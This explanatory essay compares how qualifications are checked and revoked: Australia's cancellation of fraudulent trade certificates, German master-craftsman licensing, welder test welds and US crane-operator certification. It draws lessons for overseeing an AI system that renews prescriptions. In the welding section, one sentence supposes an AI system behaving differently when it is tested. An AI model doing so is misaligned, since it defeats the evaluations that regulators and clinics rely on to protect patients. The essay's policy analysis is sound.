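The Certificate III in Carpentry, a standard Australian trade qualification, ought to be better evidence of skill than a multiple-choice exam. Australian vocational courses are competency-based, so a qualified assessor is supposed to check that each student can do what the certificate covers. But the same college enrols and assesses the student. It can also use "recognition of prior learning", in which an assessor judges an experienced worker's existing skills, and a dishonest college can make this very quick.

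The Australian Skills Quality Authority (ASQA) regulates most of the country's training colleges. In late 2024 it closed four of them, and in November and December it cancelled more than 21,000 of their qualifications and "statements of attainment", which cover parts of a course. ASQA (2025) found that the colleges had systematically issued qualifications without proper training or assessment, or had not made sure that students met the requirements. They typically claimed to be recognising prior learning, using a method that ASQA called "grossly inadequate".

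ASQA's *Regulation Report* (2026) counts more than 17,800 further cancellations between July 2025 and March 2026. When the government launched a publicity campaign against dubious colleges in April 2026, SBS Hindi gave the official total since October 2024 as more than 43,000. *Passed audit, failed practice*, by the training consultancy CAQA, puts the 2026 total above 45,000.

Most of these qualifications were in care work, and the totals do not separate the building trades. The clearest figure is for DSA Ventures, one of the four colleges closed in 2024. All 1,220 of its affected students had qualifications in building and construction, and they made up about 6.5% of the students in that first round. The Koala, an education news site, reports that they held more than 1,500 qualifications between them. ASQA's *Cancelling of qualifications* lists carpentry, bricklaying and tiling certificates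 as at risk after ASQA closed Kingsway Vocational Training in July 2025. That December, ASQA closed a college trading as Safeguard School of Trades and began the process of cancelling its certificates in carpentry, joinery and plumbing. ASQA's list also includes building diplomas from a college called Baker Ebert.

### How the regulator found out

ASQA opened a tip-off line in October 2023, with money from a government package to improve the sector. By early 2025 the line had received more than 3,200 tip-offs, and ASQA says it could act on the intelligence in over half of them. Another 3,708 arrived in the nine months to March 2026. ASQA attributes the closures to its compliance investigations and does not link particular colleges to particular tips, so it is unclear how much the tip-offs contributed. Investigators also exchange information with the police, the immigration department and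 the bodies that license trades. In March 2026, ASQA was handling more than 232 serious matters at 159 colleges, all involving alleged fraud, including selling qualifications for cash.

Ordinary inspection could not have covered much of the sector. ASQA was then responsible for 3,844 training providers and had made 75 site visits in nine months, some of them virtual, so it had visited at most about 2% of providers. CAQA points out that the discredited colleges were registered and issued nationally recognised credentials with the same standing as any other college's. An employer who looked up a carpenter's college would have found it on the official register.

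The certificates therefore depended on two checks. ASQA had checked the college, and the college was supposed to have checked the carpenter. A college that gives a certificate to everyone who pays is like the second exam in the table, but with a pass rate of 100% instead of 95%, so its certificate doesn't change the odds that the holder is competent.

### What the holders had to do

ASQA first sent each holder a notice that it intended to cancel the qualification. ASQA's *Former Student Factsheet* (2024) gave DSA's carpenters seven days to object. In a second round, people with DSA qualifications received notices dated 20 August 2025 with a deadline of 27 August. ASQA's *Notice of Decision to Cancel Qualifications* (2026) went to those who had not replied.

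The holder had to show that the college had trained and assessed them. Useful evidence included marked assignments, an assessor's feedback and a work-placement logbook signed by the employer and the college. ASQA warned that proof of employment, letters from employers and evidence of recent work in the trade would not be enough on their own. It disregarded payslips and receipts for the course fee.

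A carpenter who had hung doors well for ten years could therefore lose the certificate, because ASQA was examining the college's assessment, not the carpenter's skill. This is defensible because the certificate recorded that an assessment had taken place, and if none had, it was false whoever held it. But a cancellation is then no better evidence of whether the holder can do the work than the certificate was.

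Only about 20% of the holders in the first round replied, roughly 3,750 people, and none could demonstrate the necessary training or assessment. That is strong evidence against the colleges, because if they had honestly assessed even a small fraction of their students, some should have had marked work to send in. It is harder to tell why the other 80% didn't reply. Some probably knew they had bought a certificate, but others may have missed the one-week deadline or never received the notice. ASQA acknowledges that it may not have had everyone's correct contact details.

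Those who lost a qualification had to return the certificate, within seven days in the Safeguard case and within 30 days in a case from July 2026. Anyone who keeps using the certificate risks a civil penalty. ASQA also suggested that holders tell their employer and any licensing authority as soon as they received the first notice, because the qualification had helped some of them get a building licence. Holders could appeal to the Administrative Review Tribunal or ask another college to assess their existing skills.

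### Recalling a credential when the issuer has failed

The tribunal has so far backed ASQA in the cases about Gills College, another of the four. South Asia Times' *Tribunal affirms cancellation of Gills College registration* (2026) reports that the tribunal upheld the cancellation of the college's qualifications in May 2026. The applicant was a childcare worker who argued that ASQA lacked the evidence to cancel, according to Aussie Childcare Network's *ASQA's Stand Against Fake Training*. He could not prove that he had done the training or assessment, and the tribunal decided that the public interest outweighed the harm to him.

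CAQA Resources' *When regulation goes too far* describes a man with over a decade of experience in early childhood work who lost his qualifications, and argues that such cases punish people who acted in good faith. CAQA Resources serves the colleges that ASQA regulates, so some caution is warranted, but the objection is fair. The best evidence of an honest student's assessment would normally be in the college's own records, and a college that has just lost its registration for fraud is unlikely to have reliable ones.

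A recall also has to reach everyone who relied on the credential. ASQA publishes its decisions on the national register without the holders' names, so an employer cannot search the notice for a particular carpenter. ASQA does notify the office that keeps each student's official training record. The federal employment department (DEWR) issued a factsheet, *Cancelled VET Qualifications*, to warn employers that their staff might be affected, but a small builder who hired someone two years ago may never read it.

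Cancelling one person's qualification can cast doubt on other people's. Some colleges sold the certificate that assessors need. When an assessor loses that certificate, ASQA tells the college that employs them to identify the affected students and reassess them where necessary. A carpenter who did everything asked of her at an honest college could still face a second assessment because her assessor had bought a certificate elsewhere.

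Britain's security regulator dealt with a similar failure in November 2026 by suspending more than 800 security workers' licences after fraud investigations into BIIAB, the body that had approved their training providers (Patel, 2026, *Security regulator suspends 800 BIIAB licences in anti-fraud probe*). A suspension is quick and can be reversed, but it takes away a person's right to work before anyone has found out whether that person is competent.

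Retesting certificate holders would be fairer than cancelling every certificate. Take 100 people with certificates from a college that passed everybody, and suppose again that 60 are competent. Cancelling all the certificates removes the 60 competent holders along with the 40 others. If they all sat the better of the two exams instead, 57 of the competent holders would keep their certificates, and so would 12 of the others. Whether 12 false passes are acceptable depends on the work, and they would matter more in a nursing home than at a firm that fits kitchen cabinets. Australia leaves holders to arrange their own reassessment after they have lost the qualification. A country with a central exam could retest them all within a few weeks.

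An AI system would be easier to retest than 1,220 carpenters, since a regulator could run a new set of cases through it in a day or so. The regulator would need a copy of the approved version and test cases that the discredited tester had never shared with the developer. The regulator would also have to decide whether clinics could keep using the system until the retest was done.

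## Germany's master carpenter and the evidence on licensing and quality

German carpenters can rise from apprentice to journeyman to master, whereas the ranks in the North American carpenters' union stop at journeyman. Each step in Germany requires an exam, and with some exceptions, only masters may legally run a carpentry firm. Germany dropped this requirement for 53 other trades in 2004 and restored it for 12 of them in 2020, which let economists study the effects of both removing and restoring it.

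### From apprentice to journeyman

A German apprentice works for a firm, attends a vocational school and then takes the journeyman's exam (*Gesellenprüfung*). Under the country's craft code, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Gesetz zur Ordnung des Handwerks (Handwerksordnung)* (2024), training should normally last two to three years. The exam includes written questions and a practical piece. A carpentry apprentice might set out, cut and assemble a section of roof framing, while a joinery apprentice might build a small cabinet. A committee of employers, employees and vocational teachers grades the exam, so the apprentice's own firm does not decide whether the apprentice passes.

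The practical piece is evidence at Miller's "shows how" level, though only for the assigned task. Neither the Red Seal nor the California exams include a practical piece. Passing gives the journeyman no new legal permission, because employees don't need permission to do carpentry. The craft code restricts who may run the firm, and a qualified firm may let anyone it trusts do the work.

### The master carpenter's exam

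The master exam has four parts, which cover practical work, trade theory, business and law, and training others. The practical part sounds like a harder version of the journeyman's piece, but for carpenters it is mostly design work. The Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Technologie's *Zimmerermeisterverordnung* (2008), as amended in 2011, sets a project of up to five working days, a discussion of the project lasting up to half an hour, and a "situational task" of up to eight hours. Multiplying out the weights gives each task's share of the marks:

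| Task in the practical part | What the candidate does | Share of marks |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Prepares a building permit application, workshop drawings, structural calculations and a list of quantities | 50% |
| Discussion | Explains and defends the project | 17% |
| Setting out | Works out and marks the parts of a roof, or draws a winding stair and marks one of its parts | 22% |
| Fault-finding | Finds defects in a timber structure and proposes repairs | 11% |

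None of these tasks requires the candidate to cut a joint or put up a frame, though setting out a roof is a skill, and a mistake in it can ruin a lot of timber. A candidate could get no marks for setting out and still pass. If 50 points out of 100 count as sufficient, 90 points for fault-finding and an average of 60 for the project and discussion would be enough. Joiners have to do more practical work, since half the marks for their project are for the work they carry out.

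Trade theory is a written exam in four fields, including running a business, with up to three hours for each field. A candidate who scores below 30 points in any field fails, so strong answers on construction cannot make up for knowing almost nothing about materials. The Red Seal exam has no such minimum for its safety questions.

The Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Technologie's *Allgemeine Meisterprüfungsverordnung* (2011) governs the other two parts, on business and on training, for every craft. A master baker who wants to become a master carpenter doesn't have to repeat them. Neither part tests carpentry, but candidates need both because a master is allowed to run a business and train apprentices.

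The examiners are fairly independent. Each craft has a state examination board of four people, who serve for up to five years. The chair should come from outside the craft. The other three are a person who runs or manages a firm in the craft, an employed journeyman who is a master or is allowed to train apprentices, and a business expert. The college that prepared the candidate has no formal say, so it cannot pass its own students as the Australian colleges did.

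In Germany, a carpenter who has passed the journeyman's exam after a three-year apprenticeship can go straight on to the master exam without logging more work experience. Someone from an unrelated trade may first need up to three years of work in carpentry.

### Running a firm and training apprentices

A carpentry firm must register with the local chamber of crafts, which requires the firm's technical manager to be qualified, but not its owner. In most of the trades that stayed regulated, the 2004 reform ended the rule that owners had to hold the qualification themselves (Haucap and Rasch, 2019). The German manager resembles California's qualifying individual but has normally passed a much longer exam.

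A journeyman can also qualify to run a firm without becoming a master. This takes six years of work in the trade, including four in a position with real decision-making power, which the journeyman can prove with references or job descriptions. The route is open to carpenters but not to chimney sweeps or health trades such as opticians. A journeyman who qualifies this way may not use the title of master and may train apprentices only after passing the training part of the master exam or an equivalent.

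The master title does not expire. The chamber can remove a firm from the register when the firm no longer meets the conditions, for example because its qualified manager has left. If a firm operates unlawfully, the state authority can close it, though the authority normally needs the chamber of crafts and the chamber of industry and commerce to agree first. In an emergency it can act provisionally without them. The authority must also stop anyone unfit to train apprentices from taking them on. Most of these powers concern whether the right person is in charge, and a firm that builds bad roofs can still be validly registered.

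The step from journeyman to master therefore involves some advance in woodworking, but it mostly adds authority over a business and apprentices, which the exam tests for separately. An AI scheme that borrowed the three titles could easily put skill and authority on one scale. A system that renewed prescriptions more accurately than others would then also gain the right to supervise other systems, although nobody had checked whether it could.

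Supervising is a different task, and a regulator could test it separately. It could give the system a thousand prescription renewals prepared by another system, including fifty with known errors, and count how many errors it catches and how many sound renewals it blocks. A system might do well at this without being good enough to renew prescriptions itself, or the other way round. A master carpenter who runs a firm also signs contracts and is responsible for injured workers, and a company would have to keep those duties if an AI system did the supervising.

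### The 2004 and 2020 reforms

Before 2004, founding a firm in any of 94 recognised crafts generally required a master craftsman. According to the broadcaster DW, Gerhard Schröder's government lifted the requirement for 53 of them to make it easier to start businesses, and kept it for 41 where public safety was at issue. The crafts' own association, ZDH, also cites training as a reason for keeping it. *The Trade and Crafts Code*, which ZDH published, describes the regulated trades as particularly hazardous, as involving significant training, or both.

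Carpenters and joiners kept the requirement throughout. Carpenters are third on the list of regulated trades in DGB's *Anlage A zu dem Gesetz zur Ordnung des Handwerks (Handwerksordnung)* (2021). Twelve trades regained the requirement in 2020, according to Bavaria's state government (Bayerische Staatsregierung). They include tilers, parquet layers and screed layers, but also coopers and organ builders, whose mistakes seldom endanger the public. Firms founded in these trades after 2004 could carry on without a master.

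The reforms therefore provide no direct evidence of what would happen if anyone could open a carpentry firm. Tilers and parquet layers are probably the closest comparison, since they also do building work whose faults can stay hidden for years.

Most of the studies use a method called difference-in-differences. If start-ups rose by 80% in the trades that lost the requirement and by 20% in those that kept it, the method would attribute the extra 60 percentage points to the reform, assuming that start-ups would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups. But the German reform also made entry easier in the trades that kept the requirement, through the route for experienced journeymen and the new rule on owners. Start-ups rose in those trades too, according to ifh Göttingen's *Stellungnahme des Volkswirtschaftlichen Instituts für Mittelstand und Handwerk an der Universität Göttingen*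 (2019), a review of the research for a parliamentary hearing. Comparing the groups therefore probably understates the reform's total effect on entry.

### More firms, fewer masters

Lergetporer, Ruhose and Simon (2018), in *Entry Barriers and the Labor Market Outcomes of Incumbent Workers*, used social security records to follow workers in deregulated trades and compare them with similar workers elsewhere. They report that the reform tripled the number of businesses within ten years. Total employment did not grow, which fits ifh Göttingen's account of a shift towards self-employment and very small firms. Workers already in these trades had slightly slower earnings growth and slightly more unemployment. Lergetporer and colleagues think the effect was small because the new firms were not very competitive.

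In *Entry Barriers and Business Dynamism*, Bredtmann, Otten and Rammert (2025) studied both reforms using annual administrative data on every craft. They found a large and lasting rise in the number of new firms after 2004, followed after a delay by more closures. The total number of firms still grew.

It is less certain that the new firms were more fragile. ifh Göttingen cites figures from chamber registers showing that 69% of firms founded in the deregulated trades in 2001 survived for five years, against 46% of those founded in 2007. But this is a simple before-and-after comparison, and the firms founded in 2007 also faced the financial crisis. Studies that tried to isolate the reform's effect on closures using census samples got different results depending on the method. If survival did fall, customers lost the warranties of builders that closed, as well as some choice.

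In 2017, 26% of owners who founded firms in the deregulated trades after 2004 were masters, compared with 74% of those who founded theirs earlier. The number of people passing the master exam more than halved in these trades but fell only slightly in the regulated ones. This suggests that many candidates had taken the exam mainly because they needed it to open a business.

Between 2003 and 2009 the government also suspended the separate requirement that trainers prove they could teach, so a firm without a master could take apprentices fairly easily. After that requirement returned, the deregulated trades trained fewer people than expected from the comparison trades, according to the studies ifh Göttingen reviews. The rule about who may run a firm thus affected how many journeymen the trade would later have.

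Restoring the requirement seems to have reversed some of this. Runst and Thomä (2024) present their findings in *Deregulierung, Re-Regulierung* as preliminary. The Thünen Institute's *The impact of regulation in the German crafts sector, a first look* summarises them as a significant fall in start-ups after 2020, more passes in the master exam, and only weak signs of more apprentices.

The pandemic, which began in the same year, probably doesn't explain the fall. *Das Handwerk zwischen Corona-Krise und Rückvermeisterung* (Haverkamp, Runst and Proeger, 2021) found no general drop across the crafts in the chambers' data on start-ups. But some founders may have registered early to avoid the new rule, and that would exaggerate the drop that followed.

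### Did the work get worse?

None of this shows whether the quality of the work changed, and in 2019 ifh Göttingen found no study that had measured the reform's causal effect on it. Evidence on prices was nearly as scarce, because Germany had no price index for individual crafts. Researchers had compiled some price figures in two studies, but said the figures couldn't support conclusions about cause. The economics minister nevertheless justified bringing the requirement back partly as a way to strengthen quality, as noted in a hostile commentary from the research institute DIW. ifh Göttingen also favoured bringing it back, but mainly because of the loss of training and qualifications.

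The best German evidence of a benefit is a 2019 study by Fredriksen, Runst and Bizer, as described by ifh Göttingen. They measured the quality of firms on an online marketplace for craft services by customer ratings and by how long each firm stayed on the site. Firms led by masters had better ratings and stayed longer. This is decent evidence that customers should lean towards firms led by masters. It is weaker evidence for making the master's exam compulsory, because people who choose to take a long exam may already have been more careful workers. Forcing everybody to take it would not necessarily make the rest as careful.

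In a survey, expert assessors also attributed more cases of damage to tilers with no formal qualification. The tilers' trade association commissioned the survey. Assessors mostly see jobs that have gone wrong, so their answers can't show how often either group does good work.

The largest study of home-improvement work comes from the United States. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) used records from an online platform where customers post jobs and tradespeople bid on them. The data covered more than a million requests from 2015, in hundreds of job categories, according to JLC's *Research*, an article in the building trade press. The researchers looked at whom customers hired and compared states with stricter and looser licensing rules.

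Customers responded more to a tradesperson's reviews than to whether the platform had verified a licence, and a separate consumer survey confirmed this. There was also some evidence that customers treated reviews and licences as substitutes. In the 2020 version of the paper, Farronato and colleagues report that stricter licensing was associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with better ratings or a higher chance that customers would use the platform again.

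This is evidence against the idea that stricter rules do much to improve the quality customers can see, but it is weaker evidence about the quality they can't see. A homeowner can judge whether the electrician turned up on time and left the kitchen clean, but will usually write the review long before a loose connection inside the wall overheats. Preventing such faults is a large part of the case for licensing electricians at all. The study also compares stricter rules with looser ones, so it doesn't test whether having licensing rules is better than having none.

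### Why quality is hard to measure

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 4% of jobs done by master-led firms have a serious defect, compared with 8% of jobs done by other firms. If master-led firms did all the work before a reform and half of it afterward, the overall defect rate would rise by half, from 4% to 6%. If customers notice only a quarter of these defects before they write a review, complaints about them would rise from 1% to 1.5% of jobs. That is one more complaint in every 200 jobs, which could easily be lost among complaints about price and lateness. A study of ratings can therefore miss a large effect when defects are hidden.

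Average quality can also be misleading in the other direction. If cheap new tilers attract customers who would otherwise have tiled their own bathrooms, the average quality of professional work may fall even though bathrooms are better tiled on average. A study of paid work alone would show only the decline, and would leave out people who went without tiling because they couldn't afford a master's prices.

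Firms can also move between categories. ifh Göttingen notes that the work of painters, who need a master, overlapped with that of interior decorators, who at the time did not need one. A founder could register as a decorator and do much the same work as a painter. This blurs the comparison between regulated and unregulated trades and can make the rule ineffective. A developer might similarly describe a system that recommends prescriptions as one that only provides information.

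Even a perfect measure of the reform's effect would not show whether the master exam is a good test, because the requirement applied to whoever ran the firm. The same journeyman might have laid the tiles before and after 2004. A finding of no effect could mean that the exam is a poor test of tiling skill, or that it is a good test but the master was doing office work instead of laying tiles. Telling these apart would require someone to inspect the work of people who passed and people who failed, without knowing which was which.

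Researchers could count firms, closures and exam passes because chambers and government offices already recorded them. Nobody had inspected a random sample of tiled bathrooms before the reform, so researchers had nothing to compare later bathrooms with. An agency that planned to relax supervision of an AI system could avoid this problem if it first had pharmacists check a random sample of the system's prescription renewals, then relaxed supervision at some clinics before others. The checks would have to continue long enough for a bad renewal to harm somebody, which could take months in some cases.

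## Welders and crane operators, who are tested on the work itself

In structural steelwork, inspectors routinely check what the worker made, whereas nobody checked a random sample of German bathrooms. A welder qualifies by making a weld, which an examiner then bends or X-rays. The welding entries on the carpenters' union card are based on a test of this kind. Crane operators also take a practical test, but a lift leaves much less to inspect afterwards. The American regulator took eight years to decide whether passing the test was enough.

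### The test weld

Contracts for structural steel routinely refer to a code called D1.1, according to the American Welding Society's *What is D1.1?*. The society publishes the code but does not "monitor, police, or enforce compliance" with it (*Structural Welding Code*, 2000). The 2000 edition makes each contractor responsible for qualifying its own welders, even if an outside laboratory runs the test.

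The contractor first needs a written procedure for the weld. It specifies the process (for example, stick electrode or flux-cored wire), the steel, the filler metal, the electrical settings and how hot the steel must be before welding starts. The code accepts some well-established procedures without a test, but for any other, the contractor must make and test a sample weld. Testing the procedure separately from the welder helps because even a skilled welder who follows a bad procedure will make bad welds.

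The code also lists the changes that require a new procedure test. In the 2000 edition, a flux-cored welding procedure needed retesting if the voltage changed by more than 7% or the current by more than 10%.

The welder then follows the procedure on a test plate, filling a groove between two pieces of steel. The position of the plates matters because molten metal runs downhill. The welder works from above in the flat position and from below in the overhead position. For a horizontal weld, the plates stand upright and the groove runs from side to side, and for a vertical weld it runs up and down.

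An examiner looks at the surface first. The 2000 edition details the surface limits for procedure tests, in which any visible crack fails the weld. The examiner then cuts strips across the weld, and a plunger forces each strip into a die until it bends into a U. Bending stretches the metal, so hidden flaws open up. A flaw more than an eighth of an inch long on the bent surface is normally too big. Clause5's online guide, *Welder Qualification Test*, also lists X-rays as a way to evaluate a welder's test piece.

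This is unusually good evidence at Miller's "shows how" level, because the examiner can find faults that a customer would never see.

### What a pass covers

A welder who passes a test is qualified for the process, position and thickness tested, and for some other work that the code treats as no harder. US Army guidance on the code, *TI 809-26* (2000), explains the main rules. A welder who passes in the vertical position may also weld in the flat and horizontal positions, but overhead welding needs its own test. A pass on 3/8-inch plate covers steel up to twice that thickness, and a pass on one-inch plate covers any thickness.

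A welder's qualification also depends on the type of weld tested. A fillet weld fills the corner where two pieces meet, and a welder who has passed a test on a groove weld may also make fillet welds in the same position with the same process. *What's New in AWS D1.1 2025, Structural Welding Code*, by Green, Schlafly and Gase, reports that the current edition clarifies this rule. Passing on a groove weld through the full thickness of the plate also qualifies the welder for shallower groove welds and tack welds, among others.

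Suppose a welder passes a vertical test on 3/8-inch plate, making a full-thickness groove weld with flux-cored wire. Her employer then wins a job that includes six kinds of weld:

| Weld on the job | Does her pass cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical groove weld, 5/8-inch plate, flux-cored | Yes | Same process and position, and under the 3/4-inch limit |
| Flat groove weld, 3/4-inch plate, flux-cored | Yes | A vertical pass includes flat welding, and the plate is just within the limit |
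| Horizontal fillet weld, 1/2-inch plate, flux-cored | Yes | A vertical pass includes horizontal welding, and a groove pass includes fillets |
| Overhead groove weld, 1/2-inch plate, flux-cored | No | Overhead welding needs a separate test |
| Vertical groove weld, 1 1/4-inch plate, flux-cored | No | The plate is more than twice as thick as the test plate |
| Vertical groove weld, 1/2-inch plate, stick electrode | No | Different process |

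A foreman could fill in this table from the drawings and the welder's test record without having met her, which he could not do for a carpenter whose card says "journeyman". But the record leaves out conditions the code does not classify. She may have qualified at a comfortable height in a warm workshop and now have to make the same vertical weld from a lift in January.

### Six months without practice

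Under the 2000 edition, a welder's qualification lasts indefinitely unless the welder goes more than six months without using the welding process, or somebody has a specific reason to question the welder's ability. Clause5 describes the same six-month rule in the 2025 edition, which requires documentary evidence of use. Contractors keep this evidence in what Cameron (2014) calls a continuity log.

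If the welder in the example spent the next seven months using only stick electrodes, her flux-cored qualification would lapse, even if nobody had complained about her work. The carpenters' classification has no such rule.

However, the rule has a gap because, according to *TI 809-26*, a welder doesn't have to keep practising each position. Someone who passed the overhead test ten years ago and has since welded only in the flat position, using the same process, still counts as qualified to weld overhead.

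The log also records only that the welder used the process. The code relies on inspection of the finished work to determine whether the welds were sound. The army guidance allows revocation and a retest when a welder consistently makes poor welds. An inspector who doubts a welder's ability may also require a new test, according to the Steel Joist Institute's *Following Welding Codes and Qualifications Provides Consistent Quality*.

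### Who watches the test

A contractor that tests its own welders has an interest in passing them, because it needs them on the job. The army guidance does not require anyone to witness the test, so a dishonest contractor could submit a plate that a better welder had made. The Washington Association of Building Officials runs a stricter programme (WABO, 2023). Approved examiners must witness the tests and approve the test pieces, and the association periodically re-inspects the agencies that employ the examiners.

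Having an examiner watch the test makes cheating harder, but most people will take more care over a plate that the examiner is about to bend than over their fortieth identical weld at work. An AI system that behaved differently when tested would raise the same problem.

The Steel Joist Institute says each new employer should test its welders, but STRUCTURE magazine (2006) noted that requalifying people who change jobs is expensive. It described a central programme in which welders take their tests at an accredited facility. With the engineer's approval, a contractor can rely on these tests instead of running its own. The contractor saves money, but may then put someone to work without having seen them weld.

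### Does a certificate make a crane operator qualified?

Checking a crane operator means watching the lift. An inspector who arrives afterwards sees only the load on the slab and can't tell whether it swung within a foot of a power line or stayed well clear.

*Cranes and Derricks in Construction* (2018), a rule from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), recounts the dispute over who should check that crane operators are competent. Employers originally had a general duty to let only people "qualified by training or experience" operate machinery, but crane accidents kept killing workers. A committee that included crane users, manufacturers, unions and insurers met eleven times in 2003 and 2004 and decided that the duty was ineffective. It recommended written and practical tests verified by an outside body.

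The agency adopted this rule in 2010 and gave the industry until November 2014 to comply. At that point the certificate would replace the employer's duty to make sure operators were competent. Few people objected to the rule during the consultation, but after the agency issued it, many in the industry said ending the employer's duty was a step backwards. The agency postponed the deadline twice, eventually to November 2018.

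The 2010 rule had added to the confusion by saying that certified operators would be "deemed qualified" to operate certain cranes. One commenter took this to mean that certification and qualification were the same. OSHA replied that the phrase had only been shorthand for the various ways of complying with the rule.

Officials held more than 40 meetings, calls and site visits between 2013 and 2015. Every company representative they spoke to said they would not let someone run a crane just because that person had a certificate. Some compared the certificate to a learner's permit.

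According to the operating engineers' union, the practical exam for crane operators has the candidate raise and lower a load and guide it through a course. It does not cover lifting a load the operator can't see, judging the wind, working from a barge or lifting one load with several cranes. As OSHA put it, "a standardized test cannot replicate all of the conditions" on a building site.

A crane collapsed and killed four people. Its operator, who worked for Deep South Crane & Rigging, held a certificate for that type of crane, but this one's controls and operation differed significantly from those he knew. A federal review commission found that he was not qualified to operate it, and an appeals court upheld the finding in 2013.

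A separate certificate for every model of crane might have prevented this, but HAAG Engineering argued against the idea in a 2014 study of crane accidents, which the agency quotes. HAAG said that writing tests for the existing models would take decades, and that nobody could use a new model until its test was ready. It recommended certifying operators for each type of crane and having employers check them on the particular model.

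### The 2018 rule

The final rule requires both certification and an evaluation by the employer. The regulation, OSHA's *Operator training, certification, and evaluation*, says that holding a certificate "cannot, by itself, cause a person to be qualified". The employer's evaluation must cover the equipment, including its software, safety devices and configuration, and the lifts the job requires. A written record names the operator, the evaluator and the crane's make, model and configuration. The operator may then use other equipment if the employer can show that it does not require substantially different skills.

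The rule creates three stages, and each has its own permitted tasks, unlike the pay periods of a carpentry apprenticeship:

| Stage | Supervision | Permitted tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee without a certificate | A trainer watches continuously, apart from short breaks | Tasks within the trainee's ability, but not lifting people, working close to power lines or lifting with several cranes |
| Certified, but not yet evaluated | The same | Any task within the trainee's ability, including those dangerous lifts |
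| Certified and evaluated | No continuous supervision | The equipment and tasks that the evaluation covers, and similar equipment |

The middle stage lets certified operators practise the most dangerous lifts under supervision before doing them alone. The earlier rule barred all trainees from those lifts, even certified ones.

A crane operator's trainer doesn't need a certificate. One certification body objected that nobody would want a driving instructor without a driver's licence. OSHA answered that some of the best trainers are retired operators who let their certificates lapse, or experienced ones who struggle with written exams. It does require trainers to have the knowledge and experience to direct a trainee on the crane in use. Like Germany's separate test for people who train apprentices, OSHA's rule treats teaching as a different skill from doing the work.

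### Objections about cost and bias

OSHA estimated that evaluating operators, documenting the results and providing any extra training would cost $1,637,000 a year across about 117,000 operators, or roughly $14 each. The figure is low because the agency assumed most employers already did these things.

Certification drew more complaints about cost. The 2010 rule required certificates to specify the crane's lifting capacity as well as its type. One employer paid for an operator to qualify on cranes of up to 21 tons, then had to pay for an entirely different exam so he could use a 23-ton crane. The agency found no evidence that certifying by capacity made anyone safer, and in 2018 it made capacity certification optional, for an estimated one-time saving of $25.7 million. A certificate's narrow scope is therefore useful only if its limits match real differences in skill. A union also warned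 that commercial testing bodies profit from inventing new categories, whether or not the extra tests improve safety.

The evaluator could be biased, because the evaluator must be an employee or agent of the employer. A contractor with an idle crane and a late project has a reason to pass the only operator available. When the agency asked whether to stop requiring a new certification exam every five years, several commenters argued that employers would judge operators inconsistently, while an outside body would be impartial. The agency kept the five-year exam. It also asked whether outsiders should do the workplace evaluations, but one respondent doubted that enough of them would be available or that they would do it any better.

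Another commenter argued that the agency should drop certificates if they could not show that operators were competent. But that would have brought back the system that had seemed ineffective before 2010, in which a lenient employer was the only check.

A second check could add a lot to the better of the two invented exams described earlier, which 57 competent candidates and 12 others passed. Suppose an employer's evaluation is as accurate as the exam and its errors are independent of the exam's. About 54 competent candidates and three or four others would pass both, raising the competent share from 83% to about 94%. The share would stay at 83% if the employer passed everyone, and close to 83% if the evaluation merely repeated the exam, because the people who passed the first time would probably pass again.

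The evidence for the 2018 rule is mainly testimony and individual accidents. OSHA describes three further deaths that an evaluation might have prevented, two of which involved unfamiliar controls. It does not compare accident rates between employers that evaluated their operators and those that relied on certificates. Still, almost everyone who ran cranes agreed that a second check was needed, including companies that would have to pay for it.

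### Retesting or continued use

The certificate lasts five years, whether or not the operator has used a crane in that time. Some commenters wanted experience to count instead, and one proposed that 1,000 hours of it replace the practical part of the retest. OSHA refused because logged hours would not show whether the operator had had near misses or kept up with new equipment and rules. A certification body, which had a commercial interest in retesting, reported that at least 3,755 certified operators had failed their recertification exams. Without the number who took the exams, this figure doesn't give a failure rate, but it shows that some working operators fall below the standard.

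Each trade's rule covers a gap in the other's. A welder who uses a process every month may never have to take another test, and a crane operator can spend four years in an office and still hold a valid certificate. The employer's evaluation of a crane operator doesn't expire, and the employer has to retrain and re-evaluate the operator only when something, such as poor performance, suggests a need for it.

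### What an AI scheme could copy

A permit for an AI system that renews prescriptions could be as narrow as a welder's. It might cover unchanged renewals of common blood-pressure drugs for adults with healthy kidneys. To add patients with kidney disease, the developer would have to pass a further test on such cases. The dispute over crane capacity suggests that the regulator should have a safety reason for each limit, or developers will pay for tests that don't improve safety.

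Expiry through disuse would be less helpful, since software does not lose skill when a clinic switches it off for six months. Drug guidance may change in that time, though, and the supervising pharmacist may be out of practice. The welding code's list of changes that require a new procedure test is a better model. A regulator could write a similar list for AI systems, requiring a retest for a new model or new standing instructions but not for a new font. Setting the thresholds would be harder, because a small edit to a system's instructions can greatly change its output, and nobody has an equivalent of the 7% limit on voltage.

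The second check would take place at the clinic. A system that did well on a regulator's test cases might misread the way one clinic records allergies, much as the Deep South operator faced unfamiliar controls. Like a contractor, the clinic would have reason to be lenient, because it would already have paid for the system, and a small clinic might have nobody able to evaluate it. The crane rule lets an employer have an outside agent do the evaluation but keeps the employer responsible for the result. A clinic could likewise hire an outside evaluator and remain responsible for the result.

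Pharmacists could inspect finished renewals much as an examiner inspects a weld, but some mistakes would not appear in them. A patient who feels dizzy may need a doctor instead of another three months of tablets. If the system never asks how the patient feels, the renewal will still look correct. Somebody would have to read the whole exchange or speak to the patient to find the mistake.

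## AI systems that pass professional exams

Arguments for letting AI systems do medical or legal work often start from written exams, which resemble Canada's written Red Seal exam more than a test weld. By 2023, language models had passed all three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) and scored near the 90th percentile of human candidates on the Uniform Bar Examination, according to *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026).

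AI scores on medical licensing questions have kept rising. MedQA is a public collection of these questions, and about 60% counts as a human pass. Codex, an OpenAI model, scored 60.2% in 2022, and GPT-4 scored 86.1% in 2023. The best of the fourteen models in *From Small to Large* (2026) scored 94.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 1,233 of 1,273 questions correctly, or 96.9%, in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026). Both 2026 scores exceed the 84% to 90% that Gong and colleagues reported in 2025.

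Small models can pass too. Qwen 3.5 9B, tiny by current standards, beat GPT-4's 2023 score on MedQA. Spain gives out its specialist training places by rank in a national exam that deducts marks for wrong answers. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) marked freely downloadable models as if they were candidates. In the 2023 exam, Google's Gemma-3-27B would have ranked about 1,628th, high enough to choose from 43 of the 45 specialties.

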